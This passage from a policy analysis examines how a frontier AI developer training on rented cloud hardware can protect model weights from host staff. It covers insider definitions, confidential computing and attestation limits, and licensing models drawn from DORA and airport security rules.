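Another commenter raised a practical problem with excluding insiders. Criminal groups were in scope, and they often get in by stealing the account of someone who already has access. A plan that does not protect against a host's administrator probably does not protect against a criminal who has that administrator's password. An applicant that excludes a group of people should therefore show separately how it would stop someone who took over their accounts.

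### The policy in late 2026

Habryka suggested adding an explicit exception for major hosts, replacing the word "insider", or at least defining it clearly. Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the wording. He had also come to doubt that so much detail was a good idea.

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and dropped the detail. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund write that the old policy matched each capability level with the safeguards required to keep risk acceptable. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments".

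Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, has no list of attackers, no definition of an insider and no clause on third-party environments. It does not mention cloud hosts. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but the policy no longer specifies whom they are meant to stop.

The new text does address insiders at one much higher threshold, when AI can automate the work of large research teams or dramatically speed up AI progress. At that point, Anthropic recommends that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" should gain no significant ability to cause a catastrophe, and it expects controls on employees and contractors up to the chief executive. It is unclear whether a host's administrator would count as a contractor. These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit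 to following them alone.

Anthropic's policy is not a full statement of its legal obligations, because Anthropic says it handles California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, through separate compliance frameworks. It describes its current safeguards in risk reports every three to six months, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the security of model weights. The policy allows redactions from the public version for reasons that include contractual obligations to third parties, which could easily cover the terms of a hosting contract.

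The same gap can appear in any developer's policy that borrows RAND's levels instead of naming attackers. During the dispute, one commenter searched RAND's report for the word "insider". Nearly every passage mentioned only employees, but one gave "company employees" as an example. A developer that promises SL3 has therefore not said whether it protects the weights from its host's staff. A reviewer can check whether a policy mentions the host's administrators and, if it doesn't, should ask for a written answer.

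### When the host builds rival models

Anthropic's large suppliers include Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which all develop their own models. Unlike an ordinary thief, a rival host already has the chips to run a stolen model and engineers who could work out its architecture. It could study the weights privately to improve its own models without ever releasing the stolen one, so nobody outside would see any misuse. It may also write the logs that would record the theft.

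Rules that require two people to approve an action are also weaker here. They work against a dishonest technician because the second person has no reason to help. If both approvers report to an executive who has ordered the theft, the executive may only need two obedient people instead of one.

Even Habryka thought a theft of this kind unlikely. He guessed, without data, that there was about a 6% chance that Google, Amazon or Microsoft would consider an attempt on a competitor's weights worth the risk within a year. He compared such a theft to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which would also have seemed too risky for a large company to attempt.

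He illustrated the incentive with invented numbers. If 30% of a host's market value depends on having the best model, and stolen weights would raise its chance of having it by 10 percentage points, the theft would be worth about 3% of the company's value. With a 10% chance of getting caught, the theft would pay on average if exposure cost the company less than 30% of its value. With a 50% chance, exposure would have to cost less than 6%. One critic answered that executives don't reason like this about a crime that could send them to prison and ruin the company. That is probably true of most executives, but the example still shows how much the incentive depends on the chance of getting caught, and a host that keeps the only copy of the access logs has a lot of influence over that chance.

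How much a reviewer should worry about the host's staff also depends on the purpose of the licence. Anthropic recommends that companies under a credible shared safety regime need not be counted as threats to each other's weights. This is reasonable if the only aim is to keep dangerous models from terrorists, since a host with similar models and safeguards adds little to the danger. But the licensing system might itself be the shared regime, in which case the recommendation would remove rival hosts from every applicant's list of threats. Removing them would be a mistake if the licence also limits who may hold a model of a given capability, because a host without permission to train such a model could copy its customer's. The recommendation also offers no protection against an employee of the host who steals weights for money or for a foreign government, which could happen whatever regime the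 host has joined.

### What an application should state

License applicants should name the groups of host staff their security plan protects against, describe each group's access, and state how much effort to steal the weights the plan would withstand. This is a proposal, since no licensing body asks for such a statement today. Applicants should classify people by employer and access rather than use the word "insider". They should also specify the type of access, because permission to read the weights, an account on the machines that process them, and the ability to open a server's case are different.

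Here is an invented statement for a developer renting from a host that also builds frontier models:

| Host staff | Access | Effort the plan withstands | In scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards and repair technicians | Can touch the machines, have no accounts on them | One person acting alone during a normal shift | Yes |
| Administrators | Can change firmware and settings from the management plane | One person misusing an account, or a criminal who has stolen it | Yes |
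| Several administrators together | The same, plus the ability to approve each other's changes | The plan would detect the theft within an hour but might not prevent it | In part |
| Employees of the host's own AI laboratory | None | Attempts to get access through colleagues, without an executive's help | Yes |
| Senior executives | No accounts, but can order staff to act and change procedures | None: the plan fails if guards, technicians and administrators all obey | No |

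The last row looks bad for the applicant, but it lets the reviewer decide whether to refuse the licence, accept the risk because other safeguards are strong, or require the host to send its access logs to someone outside its control. If the application had only promised protection against "corporate espionage", the reviewer might have assumed that the plan covered executives.

The application should also include an estimate of how many people are in each row, at both the host and its subcontractors, and state who made the estimate. Habryka and Karnofsky disagreed about whether the number was in the thousands or far lower, and neither had a figure from the hosts.

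Someone other than the applicant should settle disputes over the wording. Under version 2.2, Anthropic let its chief executive or the officer in charge of the policy resolve unintended ambiguities. This is normal for a voluntary promise, but in a licence the same arrangement would let the holder decide what the licence required. For the same reason, a developer should need the reviewer's approval before it moves any group of host staff out of scope, especially once a training run has begun.

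## Reducing what the host must be trusted with

A developer can also use technical measures to rely less on the host's staff. It can keep the encryption keys itself and rent chips designed to prevent their operator from reading what they process. Cloud customers already use both measures, mostly to run finished models. Presenting them to a licensing reviewer instead of a promise from the host is still a proposal.

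### Keys that the developer holds

Customer-held keys are encryption keys that the developer creates and stores on systems the host does not control. The developer's software encrypts every checkpoint before writing it to the host's disks, so a stolen drive is useless without the key. When the run ends, the developer can delete the key and make all leftover checkpoints unreadable at once, including copies it had lost track of.

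This moves the "encryption keys" row of the responsibility matrix entirely to the developer. Under "storage and checkpoints", the host still has to keep the files available, but their secrecy no longer depends on how well the host disposes of old drives. The developer may have to trust the manufacturer of its key-storage hardware, and it takes on the new risk of losing its checkpoints if it loses the key.

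Customer-held keys do not protect weights while a chip is computing on them. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that until recently companies could secure data in storage and in transit, but data in use remained at risk. An ordinary accelerator can compute only on unencrypted data, so the developer's software has to decrypt a checkpoint before training can resume. The weights then stay unencrypted in the memory of many machines. Some of those machines must also hold the key for writing the next checkpoint, at least briefly. An administrator with full control of a machine could copy the weights or any key in its memory. If an applicant offers only customer-held keys for a 90-day run, the weights are protected on disk but exposed in memory throughout the run.

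### Confidential computing, step by step

Confidential computing is meant to close that gap by letting the host run the job without being able to read it. On NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The chip maker gives each accelerator an identity. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company fuses a private signing key into the chip during manufacture and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host. This key is the hardware root of trust, on which all the later checks depend.
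2. The machine starts and records what it loads. The accelerator runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The main processor, from Intel or AMD, sets up a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host's software cannot read. It also records a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it loads there, a practice called measured boot.
3. The processor and accelerator send signed reports of their identity and software to a verification service, which compares them with a list of approved values. This is remote attestation.
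4. If the reports match, a key service sends the decryption keys into the protected memory. Until then, as NVIDIA describes its reference design, the model stays encrypted.
5. The chips encrypt what they send one another. This covers traffic between the main processor and the accelerators, and traffic over NVLink, the fast connection that joins accelerators.

NVIDIA wrote this sequence mainly for finished models. A training run that starts from random weights has no model to unlock at the start, so the developer would instead release its training data and the keys for writing checkpoints. Attestation becomes more important later in the run, because each machine that replaces a failed one needs a copy of the latest checkpoint. The developer should make every replacement pass the same attestation check before it receives that copy.

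NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, so a report from the first day is weak evidence about the machine's state on the sixtieth day. Attestation also identifies the software without showing that it is safe. A machine running a malicious library such as torchtriton will still pass attestation if the developer approved that version of the training code.

It also matters who checks the reports. NVIDIA runs a verification service and lists a local verifier among the software components in its release notes. If the host ran both the verifier and the key service, it could approve its own machines, and the developer would again be relying on the host's promise.

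Applicants may also overstate what the hardware encrypts. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe weights as encrypted even in the accelerator's memory. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, and Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, write that the chip controls access to that memory but leaves its contents unencrypted. Jain and colleagues explain that the chip needs the weights too quickly to decrypt them on every access. Yin and Wang's measurements fit this account, since large matrix multiplications ran at 99.8% of normal speed with protection on. Anyone who got past the access controls would therefore find usable weights.

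### Which rows change hands

| Measure | What moves | What the host still does | Who else the developer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured boot and attestation | Checking firmware moves to the developer | Installs updates and replaces parts | The chip makers, and whoever runs the verifier |
| Confidential virtual machine | Isolation from the host's administrators moves to the processor maker | Starts, stops and assigns machines | Intel or AMD |
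| Key release to approved software | The decision to unlock data on a machine moves to the developer | Supplies machines that can pass the check | Whoever runs the key service |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Secrecy of traffic within the protected group moves to the accelerator maker | Maintains the cables and usually controls the switches | The accelerator maker |

The host remains responsible for the "site and guards" row because its guards still control who can touch the machines. It is also responsible for availability, since it can switch off a machine that it cannot read, and so can an attacker who disables the power or cooling. "Hardware supply" stays with the host too. The root of trust can show that an accelerator is genuine, but it cannot rule out that someone has attached a device beside it.

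The "management plane" row changes only partly. If the protection works, the host's administrators can no longer use the management plane to read weights, but they can still change settings, delay security updates or refuse to start a job.

Sometimes the additional party is the host itself. Guo and Tomlinson list Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium among the accelerators in AI data centres. If a developer rents such chips from the company that designed them, the same company signs the firmware, vouches for each chip's identity and employs the data centre's guards. Attestation could still help against a single dishonest technician, but it would add little protection against the company as a whole.

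### From one machine to a training cluster

NVIDIA's protected area has grown with each generation of chips. Hopper has a generally available mode called Protected PCIe, which gives one customer a whole group of up to eight accelerators. Blackwell adds encrypted NVLink for up to eight accelerators. The newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, protects a whole rack of 72 accelerators and 36 main processors, and VentureBeat calls it the first platform to do so.

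A frontier run with 20,000 accelerators would fill nearly 280 of these racks, so a lot of the traffic has to travel between protected areas. The current evidence is weakest for this traffic. On the Blackwell B200 machine that Asad and Grunseid tested, confidential mode blocked direct transfers between the network card and the accelerator's memory, so data for another machine had to go through the main processors at both ends. The encrypted channels it used carried about 10 gigabytes per second for each accelerator. Yin and Wang found a similar limit on the B300, where transfers from the main processor to an accelerator fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second.

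That speed is probably fine for checkpoints. If 1,000 accelerators each held an equal part of the hypothetical trillion-weight model, they could pass all 2 terabytes to the main processors in about a fifth of a second, and writing to disk would take longer. The updates that chips exchange during training are a bigger problem, because the chips send them constantly and often have to wait for them.

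A newer protocol, TDISP, could remove the detour by bringing the network card inside the protected area. The processor, the accelerator and the network card would all have to support it. Asad and Grunseid wrote in June 2026 that this support was not yet shipping on the kind of system they tested.

The switches between accelerators are a second gap. On the B300, the host runs Fabric Manager, a program that controls which accelerators can communicate. Yin and Wang found that a customer could check its own accelerators and the health of their connections, but could not verify the Fabric Manager software or the switches' routing tables. The host therefore remains partly responsible for the "accelerator network" row, even though the chips encrypt their traffic.

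On October 21, 2026, NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, a product aimed at this kind of customer. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that it lets frontier developers run sensitive work on dedicated servers belonging to other companies. NVIDIA says that customers operate and verify the environment themselves, which keeps the infrastructure provider "outside the trusted boundary". If customers also run Fabric Manager, this arrangement could close the gap that Yin and Wang found. A reviewer should ask the applicant to show that it closes the gap.

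Some hosts already offer part of what such a setup needs. Lambda, one of Anthropic's newer suppliers, gives bare-metal customers access to each machine's TPM, a security chip that stores boot measurements, so that they can attest the whole software stack. Every machine in the cluster needs to support the setup. Jain and colleagues warn that a single unprotected machine or incompatible accelerator breaks the chain of protection. Even in a cluster of thousands, one such machine could be enough to expose the weights if it received them in readable form.

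### What the protection costs

Most published measurements cover inference, which means using a finished model to answer requests. Asad and Grunseid also measured training, but on a single machine with eight accelerators.

| Test | Work | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, B200 | Training a 41-billion-weight model, 16-bit numbers | 13% more time per step |
| Asad and Grunseid, B200 | Training the same model, 8-bit numbers | 24% more time per step |
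| Asad and Grunseid, B200 | Training a 43-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model | 11% more time per step |
| Asad and Grunseid, B200 | Inference with well-tuned software | About 1–3% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid, B200 | Inference with standard software | 30–40% less output |
| Yin and Wang, B300 | Inference | 13–27% less output |
| NVIDIA, B300 | Inference | 1.0–7.5% less output |

(A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each piece of text.)

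All of these authors have a commercial interest in the technology. NVIDIA sells it, Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang work at Phala, which builds confidential cloud services. Yin and Wang's B300 figures come from single runs during a short loan of the hardware, so small differences between them are less reliable than large ones.

The inference results vary so much mainly because of software. Ordinary inference programs copy data to and from the accelerator while it computes, and confidential mode makes those copies queue. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost speed in one test by changing a single setting. The slowdown in training will probably be harder to reduce. Asad and Grunseid attribute it entirely to encrypting the traffic between accelerators and regard it as a hardware limit.

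The 8-bit result matters because AI data centres are moving to less precise numbers to speed up training, as Guo and Tomlinson describe. The computation then takes less time, so encrypted communication takes up a larger share of each step.

If the single-machine results held for a whole cluster, a 90-day run would take about 102 days with 16-bit numbers and 112 days with 8-bit numbers. It could take considerably longer, because neither Asad and Grunseid nor Yin and Wang measured traffic between machines. An applicant that proposes confidential computing for a frontier run should therefore supply results from its own test on several racks.

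Confidential mode also disables detailed performance tracing on the accelerator, because the traces could leak protected data. Without these traces, a team trying to find out why a run on thousands of chips has slowed down might be tempted to turn the protection off temporarily. The developer's key service should refuse to send weights to any machine with the protection off.

### Attacks on the protected hardware

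In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the protected areas of current Intel and AMD server processors. They extracted secret keys, including those that sign attestation reports. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that an attacker could also use those keys to defeat NVIDIA's attestation and run AI work without the protections. The attack required physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it outside the laboratory.

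Neither Intel nor AMD treated this as a flaw it had to fix. In its announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel listed the affected generations, up to the Xeon 6, and repeated that physical attacks of this type were out of scope. AMD gave the same reason in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it planned no mitigations.

Vendors can sometimes fix attacks that they consider out of scope. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD described a different attack that also needed physical access and fell outside its threat model, yet it issued updates in December 2025. But *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a real fix for TEE.fail and the similar Battering RAM attack requires changes to the encryption hardware inside the processor. A developer cannot make those changes during a training run.

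*TEE Anchor* also reasonably argues that machines in closely guarded data centres resist such attacks better. This helps against outsiders, but not against the host, which employs the guards. Attestation is meant to reduce the developer's dependence on the host, but its reliability depends partly on the host's physical security.

The attacker may not need access to the developer's own servers. If the developer's key service accepts any machine of the right type, an attestation key from a genuine machine elsewhere could make an unprotected computer look genuine. The developer should therefore accept attestation reports only from the individual machines in its inventory. This would block a key stolen from someone else's server, but not one stolen from a machine in the inventory.

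Other attacks do not need physical access. Researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed one called Fabricked in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that a malicious host could use it to read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. The researchers confirmed the attack on AMD's Zen 5 server processors, and AMD issued firmware updates for three generations. In May, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reported a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind attestation from an older AMD generation, EPYC Milan.

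These results matter to anyone renting accelerators because NVIDIA's confidential virtual machines depend on the accompanying Intel or AMD processor. The SL5 Standard's *Security Architecture Overview* lists this dependence among the gaps in current chips.

The researchers told AMD about the Fabricked flaw in August 2025, and the public learned of it about eight months later. A 90-day run could have started and finished in between, with every machine passing attestation. This delay is normal and gives makers time to prepare a fix, but it means that an up-to-date attestation report cannot rule out a flaw that a few people already know about.

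Jain and colleagues argue that physical probing could also recover weights directly from an accelerator's memory. They infer this from the chip's design and have not demonstrated it. The memory is harder to reach than a server's ordinary memory because it is in the same package as the processor. Their CloakLM software scatters the weights in memory so that a raw copy is hard to reassemble. They aim to make theft harder, not to guarantee secrecy, and they tested the software only on inference.

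### How much weight attestation can bear

For a frontier training run, cryptographic verification cannot fully replace contractual trust in a cloud provider. VentureBeat suggests that customers can now rely on verification instead, but even NVIDIA tells customers that confidential computing "does not certify a workload by itself".

A reviewer can give attestation considerable weight as protection against a criminal who has stolen an administrator's password or a single administrator misusing an account. If the firmware is up to date and the developer runs the key service, attestation is better than a promise, because the developer can check every machine and refuse to send weights to any that fails. The firmware condition matters because the attack in Fabricked required the kind of control that a host's administrators can have.

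Attestation is much weaker evidence that the weights are safe from technicians who can open a server. It makes theft harder, but the reviewer still needs to know who may enter the room, who accompanies them and whether anyone inspects the machines afterwards.

It should carry little weight against a host acting as a company, as in the dispute over host executives. Such a host also controls the firmware updates, and having to spend $1,000 on equipment would not deter it.

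The invented theft risks from the responsibility matrix can illustrate how much confidential computing could reduce risk. Suppose host B's 5% annual risk consists of 3 percentage points from misused or stolen administrator accounts, 1 from technicians and 1 from the company's leadership. If confidential computing stopped four-fifths of the account-based thefts but no others, host B's risk would fall to 2.6%. The combined risk from the developer and both hosts would fall from 9.7% to about 7.4%, nearly as much as if host B's risk were halved. However, the developer would still rely on the host's promises for protection against almost all of the 2 points of risk from technicians and leadership.

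The reviewer should also ask for a map of the run showing where weights exist in readable form and which links lie outside the protected areas. A developer that attests every machine but sends unencrypted updates between racks has protected only part of the run. The application should specify how soon after a maker announces a flaw the key service will reject machines with outdated firmware, and whether the developer would pause the run if no fix existed.

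*TEE Anchor* proposes adding an organisation's own endorsement to the hardware's report to defend against physical attacks. A host could use such an endorsement to vouch that a particular machine is in a guarded building. This would tie the host's promise to individual machines and make it easier to enforce, but someone would still have to visit the building to check that the promise was true.

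## Putting the developer, or developer and host together, on one licence

A licensing body needs to know whom it can hold to a host's security promises, such as a promise that a particular machine is in a guarded building. If only the developer is on the licence, the host answers to the developer under a contract, whereas a host that is also on the licence answers directly to the licensing body as well. Both forms are proposals. Current AI laws are closer to the developer-only form, and banking, nuclear power and aviation have working rules that resemble one or the other.

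### Where current AI law puts the duty

California, New York and the European Union all have rules on securing the weights of frontier models. None requires a licence to train, and all put the duty on the developer.

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. According to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer by "internal or external parties". This wording covers a host's technician whether or not the technician counts as an insider. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

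SB 53 gives hosts no duties. It mentions cloud computing only in connection with CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. A company such as Google has to publish a framework for its own frontier models, but not for a customer's model training on its machines. The law's whistleblower protections also apply only to what frontier developers do. If a host trains no frontier models and punishes a technician for reporting a missing drive, the technician would have to rely on California's general employment law.

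The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same wording about weights. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), reads the act as excluding companies that only host models developed by others.

The RAISE Act comes closest of the three to requiring a licence application. A large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops a frontier model in New York, although it doesn't have to wait for approval. The act requires the statement to include the developer's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but not its hosts or training sites. The state's Department of Financial Services could probably require those too, since it can ask for further information and write its own rules. Developers must renew the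 statement after any material change, so if it had to list hosts, the department would also learn when a developer moved to a new one.

The act also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a harm. A developer whose host let in a thief could argue this in a dispute over damage, but it might not help against a penalty for breaking the developer's own framework. The act has no matching penalty for the host.

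The EU's rules on weights are more specific. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. Developers that sign it commit to these measures, among others:

- keeping a register of every device and location that stores the weights
- limiting entry to data centres to the people who need it, and inspecting for unauthorised people and devices
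- checking the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could gain access to unreleased weights
- using confidential computing where appropriate.

When a developer rents computers, the host would have to do much of this work, but the Code never mentions third-party hosts. Developers promise to protect "their physical infrastructure", which may or may not include a rented building. The Code's recital on cooperation names licensees and companies that build on or modify the finished model, but not the companies that supply the computers.

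The Code's definitions probably cover a host's staff. Insider threats include hostile people with access to "sensitive organisational resources", a description that fits an administrator who can read a machine's memory. Developers must also specify any other attackers they expect. A developer that left out its host's administrators would therefore have to justify the omission if asked.

The Code also lets a renting developer explain its arrangements to the EU's AI Office. If the developer's circumstances prevent it from using a listed measure, it can choose another that achieves the same objective and justify the choice in a report. However, the report isn't due until the model goes on the market, and by then the weights may have been in the host's building for months.

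### The developer as sole applicant

In the first form, the developer applies alone, is responsible for the whole security plan and binds the host by contract. Something like this already happens without a licence. Anthropic said in July 2026 that vendors hosting its data or infrastructure must accept extra security terms, maintain a documented security programme, undergo independent audits and hold recognised certifications. Anthropic's summary does not include the contract wording, so outsiders cannot tell whether its agreements with Amazon or Google include, for example, a right to inspect the buildings.

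The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is the most detailed precedent from another industry. It has applied since January 17, 2025 (Simmons & Simmons, *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector and beyond*, 2023), and covers banks and other financial firms that depend on outside technology companies. A bank that runs its payment system on a rented cloud has much the same problem as a developer that trains models on one, because customers and regulators hold the bank responsible for machines it doesn't control.

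DORA starts from the rule, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, that a financial firm remains "fully responsible" at all times for its obligations, even when it outsources. If the cloud provider's guard lets in a thief, the bank can claim against the provider under the contract, but it remains responsible to its regulator.

American nuclear regulation uses the same principle. Under Appendix B to Part 50 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, a company applying to build or run a reactor can delegate the work of its quality assurance programme to contractors or consultants, but it keeps responsibility for the programme. It also has to check what it buys, for instance by inspecting a supplier's factory. The rule covers the quality of parts and construction rather than theft, but a training licence could also separate doing a task from answering for it. The host could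 do every task in a row of the responsibility matrix while the developer remained answerable for all of them.

### What DORA requires before and in the contract

Before signing with a provider, a bank must check that the provider is suitable, look for conflicts of interest and consider how hard the provider would be to replace, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law website. It must also consider whether a long chain of subcontractors would prevent it from monitoring the work. For a developer whose host builds rival models, the check for conflicts of interest would matter most.

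DORA then specifies what the contract must contain. The left column below lists the main terms, some of which apply only to services that support a critical or important function. The right column is an invented adaptation for a training licence.

| Required in a bank's contract | Adaptation for a training run |
|---|---|
| A full description of the service, and whether the provider may subcontract critical parts | The responsibility matrix, including the guard company and the maintenance firm |
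| The regions or countries where the provider works and stores data, with advance notice of changes | The exact buildings, with notice before any checkpoint moves |
| Protection of the data's confidentiality, integrity and availability | The host's security tasks, and the groups of its own staff that they must stop |
| Help during an incident, free or at a price agreed beforehand | Access logs and staff time for investigating a suspected theft |
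| Cooperation with the bank's regulators | Cooperation with the reviewer |
| Unrestricted access, inspection and audit for the bank, its appointee and the regulator | Entry to the building and its records for the developer and the reviewer |
| Termination rights, notice periods and a transition period | Enough notice to finish or move the run, and proof that the host has wiped its copies |

The right of inspection is called "unrestricted", but the bank and the provider can agree on another form of assurance if an inspection would affect other customers' rights. Hosts that rent one building to several developers would probably rely on this exception often.

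DORA also requires the bank to be able to end the contract if the provider breaks the law, has proven security weaknesses or operates under terms that prevent the regulator from supervising the bank effectively. The bank must have a tested plan for moving its data and services elsewhere.

Banking is a poorer model for training, because an exit plan can keep a bank's services running after its provider fails but can't recover stolen weights. Moving a half-finished run also puts the weights in a second building while old checkpoints remain in the first. A training licence should therefore depend more on terms the host meets before any weights arrive, such as clean firmware and vetted staff, and less on the right to leave afterwards.

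The contract should also set a deadline for the host to report a suspected theft to the developer. Under the EU Code, developers have five days to report a serious security breach involving the theft of weights. New York will require a report within 72 hours, but only if the theft leads to death or injury. Both periods start when the developer learns what happened. If a host waited three weeks to mention a missing drive, the developer's report to the regulator would be delayed by three weeks, and the developer might have broken no reporting rule.

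### Direct oversight of the largest providers

Besides setting rules for contracts, DORA has three EU supervisory authorities, for banking, securities and insurance, designate some technology providers as critical to the financial sector. The authorities consider how much damage a provider's failure would do, which important institutions depend on it and how easily customers could switch. They publish a list of these providers and update it every year.

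One of the three authorities becomes the Lead Overseer of each designated provider. It can demand documents, carry out inspections and recommend changes in areas such as encryption, software updates and subcontracting. It also assesses the physical security of data centres. Oversight of the provider does not reduce the bank's own responsibility.

A provider that refuses to supply information or admit inspectors can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a hypothetical host with annual revenue of $365 billion, that would be up to $10 million a day, or about $1.8 billion over the six months. The penalty only enforces the overseer's requests for information, inspections and follow-up reports, so it doesn't apply to a provider that admits the inspectors and reports back but declines to follow their recommendations.

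The overseer also has less power outside the EU, where it can inspect premises only if the provider consents and the local authorities don't object. DORA partly makes up for this by barring banks from using a designated provider from outside the EU unless the provider sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation. An international licensing body would have the same difficulty with hosts in countries that had not given it the power to inspect them. It could require the host's written consent to inspections before a run starts, when the developer and host both have a reason to agree.

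### Whether a developer can compel a larger host

A developer may not be able to get the terms it needs from a cloud host. A young company renting a few thousand chips cannot change a hyperscaler's standard contract, and even a large developer may have no other host available when chips are scarce.

The largest developers have some bargaining power, because contracts as large as Anthropic's with SpaceX give a host a strong reason to accept some inconvenience. Their power is greatest before they sign the contract and falls sharply once a training run has begun.

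A licence condition would also strengthen developers' position in negotiations with hosts. Every licensed developer would need the same clause on inspection rights, so a host that refused it would lose all of their business. Without the condition, a developer that asks for these rights is making an unusual request, and the host can point to other customers who never asked. DORA uses this approach for banks, and requires them and their providers to consider standard clauses drafted by public authorities. A small developer could benefit from such clauses even more than a large one, because it would no longer have to negotiate them itself.

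But there are many banks and only a few frontier developers, so a host could give up licensed training and rent the same chips to customers who run finished models. The clause would therefore work best if the licensing body kept its demands close to what careful hosts can already provide, at least at first.

Getting a contract signed is also easier than enforcing it in the middle of a run. Suppose that on day 50 of a 90-day run, a developer discovers that its host has stopped vetting new technicians. It can complain, sue or leave. If it tells the reviewer, the reviewer may suspend the run. At the $1.25 billion a month first quoted for Anthropic's SpaceX capacity, a two-week stop would waste about $575 million in rent. The host would know that the developer had a strong reason to settle the matter quietly.

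A contract is weakest against a host that steals the weights itself, because the host probably keeps many of the records that would prove the breach.

So the objection is partly right. Standard licence conditions could solve much of the bargaining problem, but a developer that is the only party on the licence would still struggle to enforce its host's promises. DORA addresses this by having regulators supervise the most important providers directly. Heim and colleagues made a similar proposal for AI in 2024, arguing that hosts should have legal duties in addition to those of developers. Hosts would secure the infrastructure, keep records, verify certain facts about their customers and, in some cases, enforce the rules by refusing to supply computing power.

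Legally requiring hosts to turn away unlicensed developers would be awkward where hosts compete with their customers. Google or Microsoft, for example, could delay a rival by questioning its paperwork. The licensing body should therefore confirm directly to the host that a developer is licensed, so that the host doesn't have to judge.

### Developer and host as joint applicants

In the second form, the host also signs the application and has its own duties to the licensing body. American airports have used something similar for decades. An airport with regular airline service needs a written security programme that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has approved. Airlines, caterers, cargo firms and repair companies often control buildings with doors onto the airfield. Safe Skies' *PARAS 0025 Project Summary*, a plan for research on airport security, describes these buildings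 as becoming part of the airport's perimeter.

eCFR's *Part 1542—Airport Security* (2002) lets an airport hand over the security of a marked area to an airline, through an exclusive area agreement (section 1542.111), or to another tenant, through an airport tenant security program (section 1542.113). Either arrangement must be in writing, signed by the airport and the other company, included in the airport's security programme, and approved by TSA.

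An exclusive area agreement must contain three things:

1. A description and map of each area, including every access point, with a diagram where appropriate.
2. The measures the airline will use to control entry and movement there.
3. A procedure for telling the airport immediately when conditions change, and for providing alternative security in the meantime.

The airline also has its own legal duties. Under the matching rule in CustomsMobile's *Exclusive area agreement* (2002), it must carry out the agreement, list the locations in its security programme and give TSA a copy on request. TSA can therefore deal with the airline directly, without relying on the airport to enforce the agreement.

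Other tenants may not have a TSA-approved programme of their own, so the rules require more detail from them. The right column is again an invented adaptation, in which the host takes on tasks under the developer's licence.

| Required in an airport tenant's programme | Adaptation for a training site |
|---|---|
| A description and map of the area | A floor plan, and a diagram of the networks the host controls |
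| The measures the tenant has taken on | The host's tasks from the responsibility matrix |
| How the airport will monitor and audit the tenant | How the developer will check the host's work |
| Monetary and other penalties for failure | A fixed payment for each drive the host cannot account for |
| Grounds on which the airport will end the arrangement | Refusing entry to the reviewer, for example |
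| Acceptance of inspection by TSA | Acceptance of visits by the reviewer |
| A statement that the tenant's staff act for the airport and must protect sensitive information | A duty on the host's staff to keep the security plan from the host's own AI laboratory |
| Immediate notice of changes, with alternative measures | Notice before a new guard company starts work |

TSA must also find that the tenant is "able and willing" to do the work. Some duties, such as law enforcement support and responsibility for the passenger terminal, must stay with the airport whatever the tenant offers. A licensing body could make a similar list of duties that a developer can't hand to its host, which might include the final decision on who may download a checkpoint.

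When a tenant breaks the rules, the airport avoids a violation if it shows that the tenant was responsible and that the airport did everything its own programme required to keep the tenant in compliance. An airport that never carried out its promised audits cannot use this defence. This is more lenient than DORA, under which a bank remains responsible however carefully it checked.

Two differences limit the comparison with airports. First, an airport's owner starts with the responsibility and hands some of it to an occupant, whereas in a training licence the occupant is the main applicant and the site's owner would be taking on duties. Second, it is usually clear which side of an airport door belongs to which company, but a rented server may contain both the host's firmware and the developer's software, so the agreement would have to divide tasks as well as areas.

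The airport rules also forbid two tenants from sharing responsibility for the same area. A similar rule would be useful where several developers rent parts of one building. It can't apply to every control between a developer and its host, since shared controls need work from both.

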